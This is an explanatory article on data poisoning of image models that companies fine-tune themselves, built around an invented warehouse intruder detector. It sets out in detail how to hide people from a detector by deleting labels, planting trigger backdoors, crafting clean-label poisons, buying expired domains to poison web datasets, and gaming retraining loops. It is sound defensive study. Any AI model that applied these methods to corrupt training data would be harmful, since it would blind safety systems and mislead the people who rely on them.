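# Data poisoning of AI models that companies train themselves, with camera analysis as the main example

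## What is data poisoning, and how does a company's model depend on its data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration, addition or removal of training data to make a machine-learning model behave as an attacker wants. It concerns any organisation that trains its own model, because the model learns its behaviour from examples. A person detector, for instance, learns what people look like from thousands of pictures in which human annotators have marked them, rather than from hand-written rules. Anyone who can change the pictures or the marks can therefore change what the detector reports. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers on poisoning, cites survey evidence that industry worried about it more than about any other attack on machine learning.

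### From examples to a model

Most commercial image analysis rests on supervised learning, which starts from examples paired with labels. The example might be a photograph and the label the word "forklift". The model itself is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm runs an example through the model, compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it goes through the whole dataset many times. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

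L(θ) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the examples, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, f(x; θ) is the model's output for an example, and ℓ is the loss on that example. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so training adjusts the parameters θ to fit false labels in the same way as true ones.

Few companies train a model from random parameters. They usually take a base model, often one that another organisation has trained on a very large image collection, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Cinà and colleagues describe a common form of fine-tuning in which the base model's earlier layers, which turn an image into a compact numerical representation, stay fixed, and training changes only the final stage, which turns that representation into an answer. Other companies train all the layers. In both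 cases, the finished model depends on the company's own data and on the base model's training data, which the company has usually never seen.

Before training, the company sets aside some labelled data as a held-out test set, which it uses to check how well the trained model works on images that were not in its training data. The test counts how often the model's output matches the label, so its result is only as trustworthy as those labels.

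### What a person detector reports

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image. An object detector returns a list in which each entry has a class name such as "person", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the object is in the image. Annotators draw the same kind of rectangle when they label the training images. The loss for a detector therefore has to measure whether the model found the object, whether it named the class correctly, and how well its box fits the annotator's.

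The company chooses a confidence threshold, and the system ignores entries below it. A detection usually counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotator's box enough. A common rule is that the area the boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. A person with no matching box is a missed detection, and a box where there is no person is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

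In an intrusion alarm system, false alarms are easier to notice than missed detections. A guard sent to check a false alarm finds the yard empty and can report the error. When the system misses a person, it produces no alert or log entry, and its output for that frame is the same as for a frame with nobody in it.

In an invented example, a logistics firm fine-tunes a person detector to raise intrusion alarms at its warehouse. It collects 20,000 frames from its own cameras, each showing exactly one person. It trains the detector on 18,000 frames and holds out the other 2,000. The camera at Gate 7 supplies 2% of the frames in each set.

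| | Training frames | Held-out frames |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Gate 7 only | 360 | 40 |

Without tampering, the firm's model finds 95% of the people in the held-out frames, or 1,900 of 2,000. It finds the same share at Gate 7, or 38 of 40. The firm and these figures are invented. Each frame contains one person to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real dataset would also need empty frames so that the firm could measure how often an empty yard sets off the alarm.

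### What counts as poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Removing samples is also poisoning. For example, if someone deletes every night-time frame with a person in it, the firm's detector never trains on people in the dark.

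The word "poisoning" implies intent. A tired annotator who overlooks people in dark clothing can leave the same gap in the labels as an attacker could, and the model can end up with the same weakness. An accidental gap is a fault in data quality, although the dataset alone may not show whether the gap was accidental or deliberate.

Three other kinds of attack can produce similar symptoms without changing the training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary gives a finished model an input made to fool it, for instance by wearing a jacket with a printed pattern that a detector fails to recognise as part of a person. Evasion is well documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that American state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes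 and pictures of other people. None of those attempts changed the model, whereas poisoning leaves a fault in the model that lasts until someone retrains or replaces it.

Prompt injection also happens while a model is in use. The attacker puts instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page, an email, or a sign in view of a camera that sends its images to a model that handles both pictures and text. A model that only detects people does not take instructions, so this attack does not apply to it.

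Finally, an attacker can edit the model's weights or the training code directly, without changing the images or labels. NIST's taxonomy lists one such attack, which manipulates the random numbers used in training to make the model worse on classes the attacker chooses. Keeping the categories separate is useful in practice because an audit of the dataset would not detect this attack, so the weights and the code need their own checks.

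### Three aims

Vassilev and colleagues sort data poisoning by what the attacker wants to achieve. The camera examples here use the invented warehouse.

General degradation, also called availability poisoning, makes the model worse on everything. An attacker might randomly delete bounding boxes in frames from all the cameras and draw false ones around pallets. The detector then misses people across the site and raises alarms at stacked goods, until the guards start ignoring it. Damage on this scale usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

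Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only for chosen cases. The attacker deletes the boxes around people in the Gate 7 frames and leaves the other cameras' frames alone, hoping the detector will miss people at that gate and work normally elsewhere. Strictly speaking, targeted poisoning is aimed at a few individual images chosen in advance. NIST's taxonomy also includes attacks on a subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features, and the Gate 7 attack is one of these.

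*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) illustrates how differently general and specific damage are distributed, using two attacks on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The first attack was meant to cause as many errors as possible of any kind, and poisoned examples making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the overall error rate. The second was meant to make the classifier read 8s as 3s, and less than 4% was enough to raise the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%. The error rate on 3s rose slightly as a side effect.

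A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. For example, an attacker adds a yellow umbrella to some training frames and deletes the boxes around the people who carry it. If the attack works, the detector misses people who carry the umbrella past the camera but still finds them when they don't have it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use.

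In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the best-known early demonstration, a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. They assumed that a customer hands the whole training job to a malicious supplier, which gives the attacker more power than someone who can only slip in a few images. They also retrained a backdoored network for another task, as a company does when it fine-tunes a base model. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

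Cinà and colleagues observe that the great majority of poisoning papers concern supervised image classification. Results for classifiers like these, which give each picture a single label, do not automatically carry over to detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them.

### From worm signatures to images

The earliest attacks came from computer security. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked Polygraph, a system that collected suspicious network traffic and extracted byte patterns, or signatures, that a firewall could use to recognise a self-spreading program, or worm. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the collected traffic was irrelevant noise. In the simulated attack, the worm sent a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy lacked the bytes that the worm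 needed to break in, but it shared other strings with that copy and contained text common in innocent web traffic, such as the name of a browser. One decoy per copy, or 50% noise, could make the resulting signatures useless. The team tested its own reconstruction of Polygraph because the original software was not public. Even so, the gap between the two figures indicates that a model's tolerance of random errors, such as a few per cent of sloppy labels, is weak evidence that it will tolerate errors chosen by an attacker.

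In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described an attacker who could only send emails to a victim, who would correctly label them as spam before retraining the filter. The attacker filled the emails with tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. That is about 1% of the messages, which somewhat understates the amount of poisoned data because the attack emails were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

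The same team tried a narrower attack, in which a dishonest contractor sends spam containing words that a rival's bid is likely to use, so that the filter will send the bid to the spam folder. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 target messages. Cinà and colleagues date targeted poisoning to 2017, but this earlier experiment already had its main feature, which is that the filter fails only on messages chosen in advance.

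Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) extended poisoning to images in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary, and they trained theirs to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The researchers gave one image the wrong label, then changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors on a separate set of images. In the runs they showed, adding that single image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. But the training set held only 100 images, and the attacker knew all of them, which the researchers call generally unrealistic. Work on backdoors in neural networks began five years later with *BadNets* and similar studies.

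All of these were laboratory demonstrations. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases they list involve systems that kept updating themselves with material from outsiders. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified. A firm that trains on footage from its own cameras does not take submissions from the public, so an attacker needs another route to the data, such as the access of an employee or a labelling contractor.

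## Who can tamper with the data, and at which point?

At the invented warehouse, many people affect a video frame before the detector is trained on it. Drivers walk through the camera's view, an employee picks frames, a contractor draws the boxes, and engineers copy the files between servers. Each of them could change something different. The table traces the data through a firm like this one. The roles are only examples, since companies divide the work differently.

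| Stage | Who has access | What they can change | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Anyone who can walk past the camera; the technician who maintains it | What appears in front of the lens; the technician can also alter the image | When the firm collects training footage |
| Selection of frames | The employee who picks them | Which images the dataset contains | Which scenes are already rare in it |
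| Annotation | Staff or contractors who draw the boxes | Labels | Nothing beyond the labelling instructions |
| Storage | Engineers, administrators, an intruder with a stolen password | Images and labels | Where the files are |
| Automatic labelling | Whoever runs the older model; anyone who can fool it | Labels | What the older model misses |
| Base model | Its publisher; people who can alter its training data | The weights the firm starts from, or the data behind them | Which base model the firm is likely to choose |
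| Retraining on feedback | Guards who confirm or dismiss alarms; people on camera | Labels, or what appears in front of the lens | Which footage the firm reuses, and when |
| Test set | Whoever labels or stores it | The images and labels used to check the model | Which weakness to hide |

### Inside the company

A passer-by has the weakest position, because they choose what the camera records but someone else writes the label. Someone who carries a yellow umbrella past Gate 7 every morning can get the umbrella into the dataset, but the annotator will still draw a box around that person, and the detector will correctly learn that people carry umbrellas. Attacks that work without control over the labels are called clean-label poisoning, and every label in them looks correct to a human reviewer. Vassilev and colleagues consider this restriction realistic where attackers can't reach the labelling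 process, as in malware analysis, where an attacker can submit files to a shared service but antivirus software labels them. They add that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose labels the attacker can also change.

The employee who selects frames can do harm by leaving some out. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 20,000 frames in under 14 minutes, so the firm has to discard nearly everything its cameras record. If the employee discards the night-time frames that show people, every remaining image and label is still genuine, and a reviewer who checks the dataset frame by frame will find no error.

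Annotators control the labels and need no knowledge of the model. To hide people at Gate 7, a contractor can leave out the boxes around them in frames from that camera. Doing this for all 360 Gate 7 training frames would take six hours at one frame a minute. Vassilev and colleagues describe mislabeling examples as a simple attack that works without knowledge of the model. Attacks on a subpopulation also require little knowledge, and they need more poisoned examples when the group is larger.

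Anyone who can write to the stored dataset can change both images and labels. They can paint a trigger into a frame and delete the matching box, which neither a passer-by nor an annotator can do alone. They can also wait until the annotators have finished, since the frames might not get another check before training. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, advises companies to secure data against both insiders and network intruders from the moment they take it in.

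Attackers who know more about a system can design more refined attacks. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its training settings, and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. An engineer at the warehouse may be close to the white-box case. An outsider who knows only what kind of images the firm uses can train a substitute model on similar pictures, design poisoned examples against it, and hope they also work on the firm's detector. Vassilev and colleagues call this the most popular way to attack a system that the attacker only partly knows.

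A small in-house dataset is easier for an insider to poison. One person can alter all the Gate 7 frames in a day, whereas altering 2% of a public collection of 400 million images means altering 8 million. If only one annotator sees each frame, there is no second set of boxes to compare with the first. Frequent retraining also gives an attacker who fails once another chance a few weeks later. An outsider, however, cannot download and study the warehouse's private files, as they could the full list of images in a public collection.

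### Images and base models from outside

Outsiders may still be able to alter the data behind the firm's base model. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone using such a collection has to download the images from the listed sites, possibly years after the people who compiled the list looked at them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of exploiting that delay. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. The attacker can change the images but not the captions, which are part of the published list.

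The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. They also calculated how much of each collection an attacker could control with $1,000:

| Collection | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
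|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

The face collections were the most exposed, largely because they were the oldest. PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes, short codes for checking whether a file has changed, but almost no third-party download tools used them. New collections were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to build, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains the day it came out. An attacker could have bought those domains for less than $1,000.

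To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the attack itself on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, without changing the captions, was enough to make a model trained on that copy misclassify the targeted picture in 60% of cases.

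The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. In one collection, CC-3M, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. Only one had both changed hands and begun to serve different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M either, but about 183 million of its images had changed since its release, for reasons such as resizing or removal. With so many innocent changes, a small attack would be hard to spot. The search ended in 2022, so it cannot rule out later attacks.

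A related attack in the same study targets text. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many language models train on copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on fixed dates. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a false statement into an article shortly before it is copied. The statement then stays in that copy even if a volunteer deletes it from the live page minutes later.

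All this affects the warehouse only through its base model, since the firm collects its own frames. The publisher of a base model can also plant a backdoor directly. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive when a company fine-tunes the last few layers on clean data. The attacker doesn't need to know about the warehouse, only that companies with cameras are likely to use the model. The NSA advises caution with base models whose developers give no assurances about the training data.

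### Retraining on the detector's own output

After a few months, the warehouse has far more footage than its annotators can label. The firm could let the current detector draw the boxes on new frames and train the next version on the results. But if the current detector misses a person, that frame enters the dataset labeled as an empty yard. An evasion attack, which normally ends when the attacker walks out of view, can then leave behind a false label that the next detector may learn from. The attacker only has to fool the current detector and does not need access to the firm's computers.

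Vassilev and colleagues report similar attacks on semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The attackers poisoned a small part of the unlabelled data and changed the model's answers on their chosen targets.

The closest studied example of a harmful retraining loop comes from industrial plants. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, considered a plant whose sensors report values such as the water level in a tank to a controller that operates pumps and valves. A separate neural network learns how the readings normally behave, predicts them, and raises an alarm when the real values are too far from its predictions. The rule for an alarm is:

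min over the last W moments of [ max over all signals of |predicted value − reported value| ] > τ

The inner part finds the largest mismatch at each moment. The alarm sounds only if that mismatch exceeds the threshold τ at all of the last W moments, so a brief spike does not trigger it. Because a plant's normal behaviour drifts over time, the operator regularly retrains the network on recent readings, leaving out any that caused an alarm.

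The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants the tank to overflow. Suddenly reporting a full tank as nearly empty would set off the alarm, so the attacker changes the reading gradually. In an invented example, the threshold is 5 cm and the attacker needs a reading 40 cm below the true level. They start with readings 4 cm too low, which set off no alarm and go into the next round of training. If the network adapts fully each time, the attacker can subtract another 4 cm after each round. After nine rounds the network treats readings 36 cm too low as normal, so one that is 40 cm too low no longer sets off the alarm.

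A real network would adapt less neatly, and the false readings must not make it raise alarms about normal readings. The researchers wrote two algorithms that search for sequences of false readings within these limits, and report that both worked on synthetic data and on data from a real system. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters and the retraining schedule. They argue that this is reasonable because state-sponsored groups commonly attack such plants. An attacker who does not know the schedule can estimate the longest likely gap between rounds of retraining and space the changes further apart.

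This attack depends on the operator treating readings without an alarm as normal. A person detector trained only on human-drawn boxes does not have that weakness, but a firm introduces it if it automatically labels every frame without a detection as an empty yard. Guards can also introduce false labels through their feedback, by marking real intrusions as false alarms, even if handling training data is not officially part of their job. The NSA advises companies to recheck a model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to protect that material as carefully as the original training data.

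The test set needs the same protection. Someone who deletes the boxes from the 40 held-out Gate 7 frames can prevent the firm from noticing that its detector misses people there. If the firm has all 20,000 frames labelled before it splits them into training and test sets, an annotator can put the same false labels in both without separate access to the test set.

### Documented cases

None of the real poisoning cases described earlier (Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal) involves a vision model. That is only weak evidence that camera systems aren't poisoned, since a model that misses a person raises no alert and a company has little reason to publicise such a failure.

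Some opponents of AI now openly encourage poisoning. The Poison Fountain campaign of 2026 asks website owners to feed corrupted material to the crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. This could affect a firm that builds on a model trained on web text, but the campaign cannot corrupt the warehouse's own camera frames.

The best-known accusation against an insider concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that the company accused him of sabotaging his team's model training by manipulating code. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the alleged tampering took place in June and July of that year, and ByteDance attributed it to his anger about how the team allocated resources.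 The company said only a research project was affected. It called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, involving more than 8,000 graphics processors, "seriously exaggerated".

ByteDance insiders said at the time that Tian had denied everything, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. But in October 2026 he admitted on a podcast that he had used a program written by GPT to stop another intern's training runs or make them hang, about five times in ten days. He said that the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and that the team's leaders had not intervened. He rejected the word "poisoning". 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) reports both this account and the outcome of the first trial, in which the court treated the matter as a breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away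 his internship wages. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Former colleagues dispute his version. In a report published after the podcast, they allege that he began the sabotage in March 2024 and continued until they caught him on 30 July. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises the scripts they say they found in his directory. One reversed the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the model's parameters. Another occasionally froze communication between machines, and others disguised numerical values and file times. They say the aim was to make the sabotage look like unstable hardware. Their report gives only one side, and Tian had not publicly answered it when the article appeared.

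Most of these allegations concern code and running jobs, so the case is not an established example of data poisoning, but it suggests how much a junior team member might be able to access. One of the affected projects also trained on text features, which are numerical representations of captions, and kept them on a server that the whole group shared. Anyone able to overwrite such files could change what a model learns without editing the original images or captions.

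A criminal case from Beijing shows that employees can keep access to data after they no longer need it. In 2024 a technology company told its staff to move their files off an old server cluster. About a month after the deadline, an engineer surnamed Wang logged in with his old password and used full administrator rights to delete another department's files. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it and destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material that had taken years to collect. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors argued that he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal. This was data destruction, not poisoning, because Wang was not trying to change how a model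 behaved. But he could have used the same login to alter the files quietly, and the company would have had no missing data to alert it.

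## How can altered examples bias a model without any trigger?

Training on a false label shifts the model's parameters towards a false answer. If the false labels all belong to one kind of scene, the model can learn the wrong answer for that scene and still answer correctly elsewhere. It can then miss people in that scene without their wearing or carrying anything special to trigger the error.

### How false labels move the minimum

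Training has reached a minimum when no small change to the parameters θ would lower the average loss any further. At that point the pulls of the individual examples cancel out:

g₁(θ) + g₂(θ) + … + gₙ(θ) = 0

gᵢ(θ) is the gradient of the loss on example i, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Changing an example's label changes its gradient, so the sum of the gradients is no longer zero at the old parameters, and training moves to new ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a language model trains on people's choices between two answers. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers adds an amount to the sum that doesn't depend on the parameters. An attacker can therefore look for a set of swaps whose amounts add up to the shift they want.

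In the warehouse example, suppose a contractor deletes the person boxes in 270 of Gate 7's 360 training frames. Those 270 frames are 1.5% of the 18,000-frame training set. Suppose also that the model recognises the gate from the background but cannot distinguish the 270 figures without boxes from the 90 that still have them. It must then give every figure at Gate 7 the same probability p of being a person.

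A common loss for yes-or-no judgements is log loss. It equals −ln p when the label is "person" and −ln(1 − p) when there is no label. The average over the Gate 7 frames is:

L(p) = −[90 × ln p + 270 × ln(1 − p)] / 360

This is lowest where 90/p = 270/(1 − p), so p = 90/360 = 0.25. The table compares the average loss at Gate 7 with and without the tampering.

| Probability the model gives | Loss with all 360 boxes | Loss with 90 boxes left |
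|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.79 |

With the true labels, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, but with the altered labels, it is much higher when the model is 95% sure of seeing a person than when it is 25% sure. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the detector never reports anyone at Gate 7. The labels from the other gates are unchanged, so people there still set off the alarm, and the firm's overall test score hardly falls.

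A real detector would not settle at exactly 0.25, because it scores many regions in each frame, its loss also covers box position, and some detectors give difficult examples extra weight. A large network may also memorise individual frames, so a new visitor's score would depend on which people in the training frames they resemble. The calculation also assumes that the contractor picks the 270 frames at random. If they instead delete only the boxes around people in dark jackets, the model may learn to ignore people in dark jackets at that gate and still report everyone else.

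The attack also depends on the model recognising Gate 7. If the model can't distinguish Gate 7 from two other gates with 360 frames each, the share of figures with boxes is 810/1,080, or 0.75, and the alarm still sounds. If it can't distinguish any of the cameras, the share is 17,730/18,000, or 0.985, and the tampering has almost no effect.

### The attacker's two-level problem

The contractor only needed common sense, but an attacker who can't simply change labels has to plan. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

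choose P to minimise ℓ(f(t; θ*), a), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D and P together)

D is the untouched part of the training data, and P is the set of poisoned examples. The target t is an image the finished model will see, and a is the false answer the attacker wants for it. The inner problem is the company's ordinary training run on D and P, which produces the parameters θ*. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to minimise the loss ℓ between the model's output f(t; θ*) and a. To hide people at Gate 7, the attacker would set a to "no person" and average the outer loss over many frames from that camera. They could also add a term that penalises errors at other gates.

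P affects the outer loss only through θ*, so to find out exactly what one altered pixel does, the attacker would have to retrain the whole model. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that attackers use shortcuts that don't solve the full problem because retraining takes so much computation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) addresses the problem more directly, by calculating how small changes to the training images affect the model at the end of the run. The paper uses this method to lower a classifier's general accuracy, and reports that the attack beat the best earlier one by an order of magnitude.

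An attacker who controls the labels doesn't need to do any of this. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a few mislabeled examples are enough to change a model's answer on a chosen target. For this reason, most research on targeted poisoning assumes that the attacker can't change the labels.

### Attacks on one group of inputs

*AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on object detectors for military use, argues that extensive testing would reveal a complete failure on one class. An attacker therefore has a reason to target a smaller group, such as people at one gate.

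Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this idea on image and text classifiers. They measured two effects:

target damage = error rate on the group after poisoning − error rate on the group before

collateral damage = error rate on everything else after poisoning − error rate on everything else before

The attacker could add examples but not change existing ones, and didn't know what the training data contained. So the attacker trained a substitute model on a separate set of similar images and sorted those images into 100 groups by the model's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from an image just before it gives an answer. The attacker then took images from one group, gave them all the same wrong label and added them to the victim's training set.

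The table shows the results when the attacker added as many mislabelled images as the group already had. One task was to sort small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes, and the other was to classify faces from UTKFace by gender. The figures are averages over the five worst-affected groups.

| Task and model | Layers trained | Target damage (percentage points) | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
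|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | All, from scratch | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large base model | All | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, large base model | Last only | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large base model | All | 38.5 | 2.9 |

In the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 group, 126 added images, about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, raised the error rate by 74 percentage points. On the faces, the attack did far more damage when all the layers were fine-tuned than when only the last layer was trained. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more rules that apply only to particular groups.

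An attacker with a specific group in mind should expect less damage than the table shows, because it covers only the five worst of the 100 groups. Knowing the victim's architecture also helped the attacker. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 groups with a different type of network, average target damage in the five worst groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

The team also attacked groups defined by age and race. Accuracy on people over 60 in the category that included Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2 percentage points. The model was given no age or race labels, so it must have learned features related to age and race from the pixels alone. A person detector might do the same, but results from a gender classifier can't prove that.

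These experiments also allow a rough check on the Gate 7 arithmetic. When the attacker added twice as many mislabelled images as the group already had, only a third of the group's labels were correct. No group's accuracy fell to zero, although by the simple calculation the model should have got every image in the group wrong.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) reports the opposite result for a classifier trained to recognise vehicles by their sound at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car", which was 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks used for training. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. This result needs independent confirmation. The untampered model was right 87.6% of the time, barely better than the 84.4% it would have scored by answering "car" for every recording. The paper also reports a run with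 192 changed truck labels, which is more than the roughly 182 trucks it says were in the training data.

Jagielski and colleagues also argue mathematically that no automatic defence can rule out attacks on groups. Suppose a dataset of n examples consists of k groups, and the model decides each group's answer only from that group's examples. Then some attack that adds at most n/k examples changes the resulting model more than half the time. For 18,000 frames in 50 equal groups, that limit is 360 examples. They note that real networks don't keep groups strictly separate in this way, and that the proof doesn't cover defences in which people check carefully labelled data.

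An attacker can also change labels after the files leave storage. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes malicious software inside the training system that detects images from a chosen group, such as green cars, and replaces their labels with another class, such as "bird". The attacker first trains a small model to recognise the group. Someone who audited only the stored dataset could find all its labels correct.

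### Leaving out true examples

An attacker can also bias a model by choosing which true examples it sees. Split into groups, the average loss is:

L(θ) = (n₁/n) × L₁(θ) + … + (n_k/n) × L_k(θ)

Here n₁ is the number of examples in the first group and L₁ is the average loss on them. If an employee removes all the night-time frames, the term for those frames disappears and training no longer penalises mistakes at night.

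A detector that has seen thousands of people in daylight may still recognise some people in the dark, even after training on frames with deleted boxes. If the employee removed all 360 Gate 7 frames instead, the model would probably still find people there, because it would have learned what they look like from the other cameras. Deleting only the boxes is more harmful because it gives the model false evidence about the gate.

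Choosing which examples to keep can have a similar effect to false labels when two kinds of object look alike. In another invented example, a company trains a model to judge dim shapes in night footage. The training data has 300 pictures of crouching people and 300 of covered pallets, and the model can't distinguish them. With all 600 pictures, it learns a probability of 0.5 that such a shape is a person. If the employee discards 200 of the pictures of people, the probability falls to 100/400, or 0.25, even though every remaining label is true. The attack has much less effect if the model can distinguish people from pallets.

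*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes an attacker who sees the dataset before choosing which examples to delete from one who has to choose without seeing it. Like the first attacker, the employee who selects frames sees every picture they discard. A fault that randomly loses the same number of files would usually do less harm, because it would remove similar proportions of the pictures of people and the pictures of pallets.

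### Correct labels, altered pictures

According to *SAGE* (2026), clean-label poisoning, which alters the image but not the label, survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, based their clean-label attack on the model's internal features. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features, and the last layer of the network then treats them alike.

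The attacker picks a target image t, such as a fish, and wants the model to call it a dog. They start from an ordinary picture b of a dog and look for an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

Here h(x) stands for the features the network computes for x, and the bars measure distance. The first term brings the image's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the original dog, and β sets the weight of this term. A reviewer sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". Training then adjusts the last layer's boundary so that the altered image falls on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, often falls on that side too.

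The researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of a network called InceptionV3, using 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They repeated the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, and a single poisoned image succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. But the conditions favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit every one of them, including the poisoned image. The researchers say such attacks can't generally succeed every time.

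When all the layers of a smaller network could change, one poisoned image no longer worked, because the earlier layers learned to separate it from the target and its features moved back among those of its own class. The attackers then used 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the false answer was "dog". With planes as targets, the attack worked 70% of the time on those that were already hard for the model to classify, compared with 53% on randomly chosen ones.

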